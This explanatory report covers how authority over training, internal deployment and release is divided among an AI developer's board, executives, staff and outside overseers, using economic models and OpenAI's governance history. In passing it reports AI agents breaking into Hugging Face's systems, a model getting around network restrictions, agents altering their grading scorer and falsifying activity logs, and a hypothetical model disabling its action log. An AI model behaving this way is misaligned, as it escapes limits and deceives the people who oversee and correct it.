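# Dividing authority among an AI developer's board, staff and external overseers

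## Who decides what at an AI developer

The governance of an AI developer is the set of rules and habits that determine who decides what the company trains, uses and releases, who checks those decisions, and who can stop them. "AI developer" here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Like any company, it has owners, directors, a chief executive and staff. Its decisions can affect more people than most companies' decisions do. For example, a model that can break into computer systems may harm people who have never dealt with the developer, sometimes before the model goes on sale. Outside evaluators and governments have therefore sought a say in decisions that company law leaves largely to the company.

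### The decisions in a model's life

Before a model is trained, researchers choose which ideas to pursue and ask for computing power, and someone senior approves the pre-training run, the long and costly first phase in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of research questions and experiments "direction-setting". It reserves "authorization" for approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Examples include starting a costly pre-training run, deploying a model, and weakening in any way the oversight of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

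People still authorize these decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, who drew on public sources, they include chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees. But AI is quickly taking on more of the work they authorize. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" work if it completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised and approved the result.

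After pre-training comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. At this stage, the developer often has to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two warning signs from August 2026. OpenAI's agents had compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

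Thresholds of this kind come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that frameworks also set out when the developer runs its tests and under what conditions it will halt. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The developer writes its own framework and can change it. Frameworks also tend to be clearer about procedure than about responsibility. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers and found that protocols for go/no-go decisions were the strongest element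 of decision-making, while nine of the twelve scored 25% or less for saying who owns a risk.

Unlike a framework, which covers every model, a safety case concerns one activity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An engineer might start from the claim that agents in a training run cannot reach the internet, break it into smaller claims about the network, the monitoring and the staff on call, and attach evidence to each. A reader can then see which failed test would invalidate the argument. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those in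 aviation or nuclear power, as a future goal.

Next, the developer's own staff begin to use the model, usually well before the public hears of it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for access and use only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version often has fewer safeguards than the one customers later get, and wider permissions, which may let it read the company's code, change experiments or launch training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and this has happened. By August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

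A company can withdraw internal access to a model, so a decision to grant it is easier to reverse than a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such reversal. Staff had limited use of a model built to work alone for long periods, and it got around restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The earlier tests had missed the behaviour, so the company learned of the danger only by deploying the model, which is an argument for starting small. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

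Someone has to decide whether to release a model publicly, and also choose the customers, the safeguards and the date. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after a request from the Trump administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The executive order behind the request called for voluntary cooperation. Developers sometimes decide against release altogether. In September, the Otago Daily Times reported one such decision in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

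When something goes wrong, someone must decide that there is a problem and then decide to intervene. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Pistillo and colleagues cite another OpenAI incident, in which an automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a faster system, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to reach the decision, which depends partly on whether the person on duty may act alone.

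The next decisions concern disclosure, including whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Laws in California and New York now require some reports, but much of what outsiders learn still depends on what the company chooses to publish. Finally, the developer retires a model by withdrawing it from service and decides whether to keep a copy. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can stop supporting the model but can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

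### The parties and their legal duties

Shareholders own the company and usually elect its directors. They see financial results and public statements but rarely test results, and most want their shares to rise in value. The board has the highest authority inside the company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it delegates nearly everything else. Most directors work part-time and know mainly what management tells them. The chief executive has a view of the whole firm, sets the timetable, and has to weigh safety against revenue, the next funding round and rivals' upcoming releases.

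Employees know the most about any particular model. Safety staff know which tests failed and which nobody ran, and research staff know how the training went, including any shortcuts. Safety staff generally want more time and research staff more computing power, though many in both groups hold shares and many researchers worry about the risks. Outside evaluators know only what their access let them see, and they want both to report accurate findings and to be invited back. Regulators want to protect the public and often also want their country's AI industry to stay ahead, and they depend heavily on companies' reports. Courts get involved after the event and know only what the parties present to them. The people with legal authority thus tend not to be the people with detailed knowledge, which is why formal authority, the right to decide, can differ from real authority, effective control over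 the decision.

Under company law, directors owe the company fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after another's interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. In Delaware, the American state whose law governs many large companies, courts seldom second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith and on adequate information. A board that reads the evidence and approves a risky release is therefore fairly safe from a shareholder lawsuit, even if the release goes badly.

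Directors of an ordinary company may consider public safety mainly as part of serving shareholders' long-term interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written in its charter. Delaware's statute does not say how much weight each deserves, and it lets only shareholders with a minimum stake, not the public, sue over the balance. In practice, the form gives directors good legal protection if they choose to delay a profitable model, but puts much less pressure on them to do so.

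### Kinds of decision right

A decision right is a recognised power over a given decision. People often speak of "having a say" in a release, and they may mean any of six things.

| Right | What the holder can do | If others disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put a decision on the agenda and make the first case for it | The proposal goes nowhere without approval |
| Approve | Give the consent that an activity needs before it starts | The activity may start unless someone holds a veto |
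| Veto | Block an activity that others want to approve | The activity does not start unless the rules allow an override |
| Halt | Stop an activity that is under way or on the calendar | It stays stopped until someone with the power to restart it does so |
| Review | Examine the evidence and give an opinion | The decision-maker may go ahead, perhaps with written reasons |
| Be informed | Receive certain information by a certain time | The decision stands, but the holder can use other rights in time |

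An approver and a veto-holder can both prevent a release, but their inaction has opposite effects. If a board never meets, a release that needs its approval is blocked, while a release it can only veto goes ahead.

If some people have the right to halt training, it matters who may restart it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out a design for a single large project under a board that Congress would empower. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first, short halt. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and training would resume only after the technical team had presented a safety case to the board. The design makes it easier to stop than to restart, on the view that an unnecessary pause does less harm than a disaster.

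Review is the right that outsiders most easily mistake for a stronger one. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from stop authority, the power to halt an activity. A person who can only recommend a stop, ask for a delay or publish a concern does not have that power. They say outside evaluators today can review and warn, but cannot halt the activity. The same gap can exist inside a company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may reject the recommendation. The Future of Life Institute wants that power of override removed. There is a case for keeping one, because a safety group with an absolute veto could block a release on weak evidence, and nobody answerable for the whole company could correct it.

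### One release under four arrangements

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, is nine days from releasing a model. A member of the safety staff finds that the model switches off the log of its actions in about one of every 200 long coding sessions. Fixing this would take three weeks. The chief executive has seen the finding, considers the fault tolerable, and knows that a competitor will release a model this month. The board next meets in five weeks. An outside evaluator finished its work a month ago, on an earlier version that did not have the fault.

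Under one arrangement, the head of safety reviews a model, the chief executive approves its release, and the board hears about the decision afterwards. At Larkfield, the head of safety writes a critical opinion, but the company releases the model on the ninth day. The directors read the opinion a month later, when customers already depend on the product.

If the head of safety can instead halt a release and only the board can lift the halt, the release stops, even though everyone holds the same views about the fault. The chief executive must then call a special meeting and persuade the directors, who will ask why three weeks are too long to wait. The directors may still side with the chief executive, but the burden of getting a decision now falls on the person who wants to go ahead.

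Requiring the board's approval may achieve less, even though it sounds stricter still. The chief executive calls the special meeting and proposes the release, and the chief executive's staff write the paper for the directors. If the head of safety has no right to address the directors, they may see the fault mentioned only in one line of an appendix. The board then approves the release, and the model still goes out on the ninth day.

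In the final case, the outside evaluator has a veto. It tested a version without the fault and has no right to hear about later findings, so it sees no reason to object. Although a right to be told of every serious test result up to the day of release looks like the weakest entry in the table, it would make the veto worth having.

### Why release is a late decision

Even the best of these arrangements would come into play only after the decisions that led to the fault. Months earlier, Larkfield's researchers built training tasks that rewarded the model for finishing, regardless of the log. Whoever chose the tests left out long sessions. An engineer may have seen a gap in a log during internal use and filed it as a minor bug. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want a record of the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which training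 environments the developer filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. Junior staff may make many of these decisions without thinking of them as safety decisions.

Financial commitments also narrow the choice. By the time a model is ready, the developer has paid for the training and has often committed to spending much more. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology publication, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments can still refuse to release a model, as OpenAI did in September, but refusing at that point costs far more than changing the training plan at the start would have.

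Decisions about release also come too late to prevent some harm. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were in internal training and testing, and no customer was involved. A developer that decides not to release a model may also keep using it internally. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because developers use their most capable systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. An unreleased model can still write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

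## How unequal information moves control away from those who formally hold it

Larkfield's directors could approve or refuse the release, but their decision depended on a paper that the chief executive's staff had written. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act on their behalf, but the agent knows things the principal can't readily observe and wants something slightly different. A homeowner who asks a builder whether the roof needs replacing has this problem, because only the builder has inspected the roof and the builder would be paid to replace it.

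The problem recurs at every level of AI governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that society relies on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives. In each relationship, the people who decide may know more than those who depend on them, and may have stronger reasons to go ahead than to pause. Appointing a supervisor adds another such relationship, since the supervisor may depend on the developer for information, access and expertise, and outsiders may struggle to judge the supervisor's work.

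Three economic models help to show when a poorly informed board loses control and how much it loses, though they concern organisations and advisers in general and the oldest dates from 1982.

### When the board approves what staff propose

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled the difference between formal and real authority. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a poorly informed superior usually doesn't, for fear of choosing something worse.

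Suppose Larkfield has to choose among several plans for its next AI system, which all look alike at first. At least one would turn out very badly, so anyone who has learned nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick at random. The board studies the plans and has probability E of learning what each would bring. The research staff also study them and have probability e of learning the same. Both probabilities rise with effort, and each further increase takes more effort as certainty gets closer.

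If the board is informed, it picks its favourite plan, which is worth B to it. If only the staff are informed, they recommend their own favourite, which is worth αB to the board on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two sides' interests coincide. The board approves the recommendation, since αB is better than nothing. If neither side has learned anything, nothing happens. Before the cost of its own effort, the board can therefore expect

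EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Take B = 1 and α = 0.6, and compare a distant board with one that looks more closely:

| | E | e | Board's choice prevails | Staff's choice prevails | No plan | Board's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant board | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% | 0.532 |
| Closer board, same staff effort | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Closer board, less staff effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.62 |

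The distant board has all the formal authority, yet its own choice prevails in only one case in ten.

Staff effort falls because staff benefit from their work only when their recommendation prevails, which requires an uninformed board. When E rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that the board is uninformed drops from 90% to 50%, and the reward for effort drops with it. If the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, e would fall from 0.8 to about 0.44, close to the last row of the table.

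The closer board still does better, but by 0.088 instead of 0.208, and that smaller gain has to cover the directors' extra time. Close control hurts a board most when its staff want nearly what it wants. With α = 0.9, the distant board expects 0.748, while the closer one, with the same drop in staff effort, expects only 0.68. The two boards do equally well at an α of about 0.77, and above that, looking harder leaves the board worse off even before it counts the directors' time.

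This argument applies when the staff's job is to find something out. Aghion and Tirole contrast such work with cases like embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. An AI developer has both kinds of work. Larkfield's board can check whether anyone has skipped a required test without discouraging much initiative, but if it second-guesses every judgement of the people who look for faults that nobody has listed, they may search less hard.

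Overload and urgency shift real authority further towards staff. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-designed organisation always overloads the superior somewhat, because this makes the superior's promise not to interfere believable. When a product will soon be obsolete, a long investigation uses up the time in which it could earn money, so the superior takes a quick look and approves. Directors who first hear of a release nine days beforehand are in a similar position.

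A board can also let staff start without approval but keep the power to stop them later, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Stopping work that has already begun causes some loss, so the board intervenes only when it expects to gain more than it would lose. Staff keep more initiative than they would if they needed prior approval. However, as spending on a training run mounts, the board will find fewer mistakes worth correcting.

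Outsiders cannot easily tell who has real authority. Counting how often superiors overrule their staff leaves out the proposals that staff never make because they expect a refusal. A board that has never blocked a release might be powerless, or staff might predict its decisions so well that they never bring it a release it would block.

In the model, staff also have a reason to withhold information from the board, and those with the most to tell may have the strongest reason. Sharing information that makes the board's own enquiries easier also makes the board's favourite plan more likely to prevail. Staff therefore gain from sharing only if β, the fraction of their full benefit that they get under that plan, is greater than e, their own chance of finding the plan they like best. If β is 0.6, staff with an e of 0.8 do better to say nothing, while staff with an e of 0.4 do better to share.

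### Advice that the board cannot check

A board that asks for advice still has to judge how far to believe it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows the facts and a listener who makes the decision. The listener can't check what the adviser says, and the adviser faces no direct penalty for lying. Economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose Larkfield's board is choosing how widely to release an AI system, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). The board's ideal figure, t, depends on results that only the chief executive has seen. To the directors, every value of t is equally likely. The chief executive's ideal figure is t + b, where b is the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual figure and its ideal. The chief executive speaks to the board before it decides, and nobody is punished for what was said.

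If the directors believed every number, a chief executive whose results justified 0.40 would say 0.45 when b is 0.05. The directors would expect this and subtract something, the chief executive would add more to compensate, and the directors could no longer learn anything from exact numbers. They can still learn from coarse grades. A chief executive who would like slightly more than the evidence supports may still not want to report "wide" instead of "moderate", because the board's response would then go further than the chief executive wants.

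In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) explains that each border between two grades must fall where an adviser with exactly that result is indifferent between reporting either grade. In the example, this makes each grade wider than the one below it by 4b. With N grades, the extra widths relative to the narrowest grade add up to 2N(N − 1)b. Since the scale has length 1 and the narrowest grade must have some width, the largest possible number of grades is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

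With b = 0.05, three grades take up 0.6 of the scale and four would need 1.2, more than the whole scale, so the chief executive can convey at most three: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. A recommendation to hold back is fairly precise, while a recommendation to release widely covers more than half the scale, so the board learns more from advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning. With b = 0.25, even two grades would need the whole scale, so the board learns nothing useful and chooses 0.5 whatever it hears.

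| Bias b | Grades the adviser can convey | Share of the board's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

The last column measures uncertainty by the variance of t, and all these figures are upper limits. Sobel notes that there is always another equilibrium, in which the adviser says nothing meaningful and the listener ignores the advice. It exists even when their interests are identical, so a company can have honest staff and still fail to communicate. Advice also fails if the adviser wants the same thing whatever the facts are. A chief executive who would favour release on any test results conveys nothing by recommending it.

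By the same arithmetic, the board can do better by giving up the decision. At a bias of 0.05, its expected loss is about 0.016 if it decides on the best available advice, but only 0.0025 if it lets the chief executive choose. At 0.25, the losses are 0.083 and 0.0625. The board does better to delegate in both cases because it loses less from the chief executive's bias than from its own ignorance. This holds only while the bias is small compared with what the board doesn't know. A director who feared one catastrophic release also would not average losses in this way.

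An expert may not need formally delegated authority to control a decision. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown. They found an equilibrium in which the listener makes the decision but the outcome is exactly what the expert would choose with full authority. Choosing training plans and safeguards for an AI system is arguably more like this than like choosing a point on a line.

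### Why executives may tell a strict board less

Directors usually both advise and monitor the chief executive, and these roles can conflict. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) argues that a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also gives the directors what they need to interfere. A chief executive may therefore share less with a stricter board.

In the October 2005 working paper on which the article builds, the chief executive learns which set of projects is worth examining and decides whether to tell the board. Directors have time to investigate only one set, so their enquiries are useless unless they learn which one matters. They then choose how hard to monitor. If monitoring succeeds, the board imposes its own choice of project; otherwise, the chief executive chooses after hearing the board's advice. The chief executive cannot verify that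 advice, and directors slant it because they and the chief executive want different projects. The chief executive also values being in control for its own sake.

A board monitors harder when it is informed, because the project it would impose is then well chosen rather than a guess. With a disagreement of 0.05 over projects, as in the three-grade example, sharing information makes the board about seven times as likely to take control. That ratio is the same for every board, but the probability itself rises most for independent directors, who find it easier to oppose the chief executive. A chief executive who values control enough will tell the board nothing once its independence passes a certain level, because better advice no longer makes up for the risk of losing control. The more the chief executive values control, the lower that level is.

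Whether shareholders should want a friendly board depends on how much the chief executive values control. If the chief executive cares little about it, even a fully independent board hears everything. If the chief executive cares more, Adams and Ferreira show, shareholders may do best with directors just friendly enough to keep the chief executive talking. If the chief executive cares more still, directors that friendly would provide too little oversight, and shareholders do better with a fully independent board, even though the chief executive tells it nothing. This last case arises only if the directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts for themselves, so the value of independence depends partly on whether the board has its own sources.

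Another option is to separate the roles of advising and supervising. Some European countries have separate management and supervisory boards, which lets the chief executive seek advice from people who will not use the information to take control. Adams and Ferreira see the audit committee of an ordinary board as a partial version of this. An AI developer could likewise separate directors who advise on strategy from those who can halt a release, but the second group would still need another way to get the facts.

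The case for a friendly board also depends on judging outcomes by shareholders' interests, as the model does. If a chief executive speaks openly to directors who then approve a profitable release that harms outsiders, that counts as a success in the model. A public benefit corporation has to balance other interests too, so it has more reason to accept some loss of openness in return for directors who are willing to refuse.

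### What could bring information and authority back together

Evidence that the board can verify does more to inform it than better-worded reports do. Suppose Larkfield's staff can show the directors a score out of ten, which they can't fake, for how reliably the AI system keeps its log running. A team with a ten will show it. The directors then know that any hidden score is nine or lower, so a team with a nine shows it too, and so on down the scale, until only a team with the worst score has nothing to gain by showing it. Sobel traces this argument to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom around 1980. Staff may therefore disclose bad results without being ordered to, because the directors would take silence as a sign of something worse.

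The argument holds only if the directors know that a score exists and everyone agrees on what counts as a better one. If a team might never have run the test, the directors can't tell whether its silence hides a bad score. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the listener is unsure how much the adviser knows. A board that wants disclosure to work should therefore require certain tests in advance, so that it can learn something from a missing result.

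There is another reason to settle the tests early. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) finds that an adviser who must spend resources to gather information passes on everything they learn. The adviser's interests then affect what they choose to investigate. A report can therefore be complete and honest but still leave out a danger because nobody looked for it.

Verifiable evidence also gives an uninformed board a way to use its formal authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the plausible plans would harm the superior. Without knowing which plan it is, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the staff prove that their proposal isn't the harmful one. The staff still get to choose among the acceptable plans. A safety case could work the same way, provided the board is willing to withhold approval when the evidence is missing.

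A second informed source can also help, depending on its bias. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that consulting two perfectly informed experts is never beneficial if both are biased in the same direction. In the published version (2001), consulting two experts with opposite biases is always better than consulting one, and a debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal all their information. Larkfield's board would thus learn little from hearing a sales director after the chief executive if both want an early release. It would learn more from a head of safety who tends to prefer delay, especially if the head of safety and the chief executive could answer each other in front of the directors.

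Penalties for concealment are meant to deter silence and false reports. Sobel treats verifiable information as the extreme case, in which the consequences of lying are so severe that nobody does it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses the cases between that extreme and cheap talk. Such penalties are difficult to apply because it is hard to prove what someone knew. Adams and Ferreira note that directors with little time may not know what information they need, which makes it hard to write a contract that punishes withholding it. A chief executive may also be silent because they learned nothing, so punishing silence can punish the innocent. And a penalty that applies only to known facts gives people a reason not to find out. A duty to run certain tests and keep the results is easier to enforce than a duty to report anything important.

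Bringing the staff's interests closer to the board's improves advice directly, as the table of biases shows. Aghion and Tirole suggest that recruitment, training, career paths and pay can all do this. But closer interests also give the board less reason to inform itself. In their model, the board's gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B. With B = 1 and e = 0.8, it falls from 0.52 to 0.28 when α rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A board that trusts its staff will check less, and may miss a mistake that both sides would want to correct. It also matters whose interests the staff come to share. Company shares may bring an engineer's interests closer to those of investors, but no closer to those of outsiders whom a bad release would harm.

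### When staff do not understand the system either

In all three models, somebody inside the company can learn the truth, and nobody is confidently wrong. Sobel and Crawford's adviser knows the exact value of t, Adams and Ferreira's chief executive knows which projects matter, and Aghion and Tirole's staff either learn everything about the plans or know that they have learned nothing. Staff at an AI developer can be confidently wrong about their systems, because they train them on data and rewards and then have to work out from tests what they have learned to do. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic but had not yet grasped its significance, so even a frank report to the board at that point would have left out the most important fact.

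Penalties and shared interests make staff more willing to speak, but can't make them report a fault they haven't recognised. A second expert may be more useful than Krishna and Morgan's model suggests. In their model, both experts already know the truth, so a second one with the same bias adds nothing. If neither expert fully understands the system, two with identical interests may still find different faults by using different methods.

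Verifiable evidence also becomes harder to define. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other side can check it instantly and at no cost. Few test results on an advanced AI system meet that standard, and the system may interfere with the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their activity logs. The researchers recommend that a separate monitoring system, and never the agent, should record what an agent did. A board that relies on logs therefore needs to know who or what could have changed them.

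The models also assume a safer default than an AI developer has. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if neither side knows enough, no project goes ahead and nobody loses anything. At an AI developer, a training run that has already started continues until someone stops it, and AI agents already deployed inside the company keep working. An uninformed board that does nothing has in effect allowed both. The formula also assumes that the staff's choice is, on average, worth something to the board, so approving it is better than doing nothing. If a proposal could cause severe harm, routine approval may be worse than refusal. Aghion and Tirole give the risk of very bad decisions as a reason for a superior to keep formal authority.

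## Who appoints and removes the board, and what directors must put first

Directors have formal authority over a release, so it matters who appoints them and who can remove them. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, usually with one vote per share, and can vote directors out if profits disappoint. OpenAI has given this power to a charity, and Anthropic has given most of it to a trust whose members own no shares. Both companies want their directors to be able to turn down a profitable release without losing their seats.

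Appointing directors is a slow way to control a decision. Suppose a trust elects four of Larkfield's seven directors, and the trustees learn two days before the release that the model switches off its log. They can't halt the release. They can urge their four directors to call a meeting, or replace them, but by the time they find people willing to serve and explain the fault to them, customers will have the model. The trustees have more influence beforehand, because they can pick directors who ask to see test results. A chief executive who expects hard questions from the board may then propose a later release date.

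### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and neither investors nor staff could vote a director out. The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, a phrase quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

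The directors gave no examples at the time, but Toner gave some in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, the directors could not tell how well those processes worked and so could not supervise them.

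Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had already announced that it would hire both men to lead a new research group, and the signatories said it had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an outside review.

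The directors lost because most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave, not because a court overturned their vote. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so a team that moved there could have continued much of the same work, leaving the board in control of a company with hardly any staff. Employees also had money at stake. A planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would have let many of them turn their shares into cash.

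The directors had also given other people little reason to take their side. Staff and investors could not check the charge that Altman had misled the board, and many had worked with him for years. Toner later said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he knew. Secrecy helped them reach the vote, but it meant they had not prepared senior staff or Microsoft. They also had no lasting successor ready, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

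Later evidence has not settled who was right. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and, in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. This is hard to reconcile with Toner's complaint about safety information. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed her complaint.

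Sutskever gave a fuller account in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He also said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The board had the legal power to remove Altman throughout that year, but could not use it until its membership changed.

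### OpenAI's foundation and the corporation it controls

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a special class of shares that carry the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and a power to remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The terms are in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

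Some of these rules keep the foundation from gradually losing power. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge important assets, amend its governance guidelines, or create other shares that could vote for directors. Without that last requirement, a company short of money could leave the foundation's shares untouched and give new investors some of the votes.

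The foundation's board would have to remove a director of the corporation, but when the structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and may observe the corporation's board meetings. If the corporation's directors approved something reckless, most of the foundation's directors would have to judge their own decision. The agreements require people who serve on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each. This training may help a conscientious director, but it doesn't provide an independent review of the board's decisions.

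The attorneys general therefore also required OpenAI to add, by late October 2026, at least one more director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors, but gave each a seat on both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI's website features as a customer. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He mentioned no seat on the corporation's board. If he has none, he is the second foundation-only director that the agreements require.

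Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A director with those views and a technical background is less likely than most to rely on management's account of a test. That independence is valuable under Adams and Ferreira's model, in which independent directors are most valuable when they can learn the facts for themselves. But two foundation-only directors can't outvote the rest, so their influence depends on persuading colleagues who also have duties to the corporation.

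The agreements also set what the corporation's directors must put first. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its purpose against profit. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. If Larkfield had this rule, its directors could not cite harm to the quarter's sales as a reason to reject a three-week delay.

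The directors might still reach the same answer by arguing that Larkfield is more careful than its competitor, that losing customers would weaken it, and that an early release therefore serves humanity. Someone also has to decide whether a question is about safety. The directors might treat the missing log as a safety matter but the release date as a commercial one. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security" for this purpose, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the contract language that defines it.

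The duty binds directors, but employees make most of the relevant decisions. In the Hugging Face incident, staff decided how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it and when to resume the tests. Not For Private Gain lists the mission-only duty as "potentially noncompliant", largely because of incidents like this one. The incident is good evidence of poor supervision but weaker evidence that directors put profit ahead of the mission, because they may never have considered the question.

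The attorneys general can correct any of this only to the extent that they learn about it. They meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders and may hire experts at the foundation's expense. They receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation or an amendment that reduces the foundation's own share rights. As supervisors of charities, they can investigate the foundation and ask a court to enforce its directors' duties. These powers suit a proposed change to the company's legal structure, which takes time and leaves documents, but an ordinary decision to continue a risky test does not require that notice.

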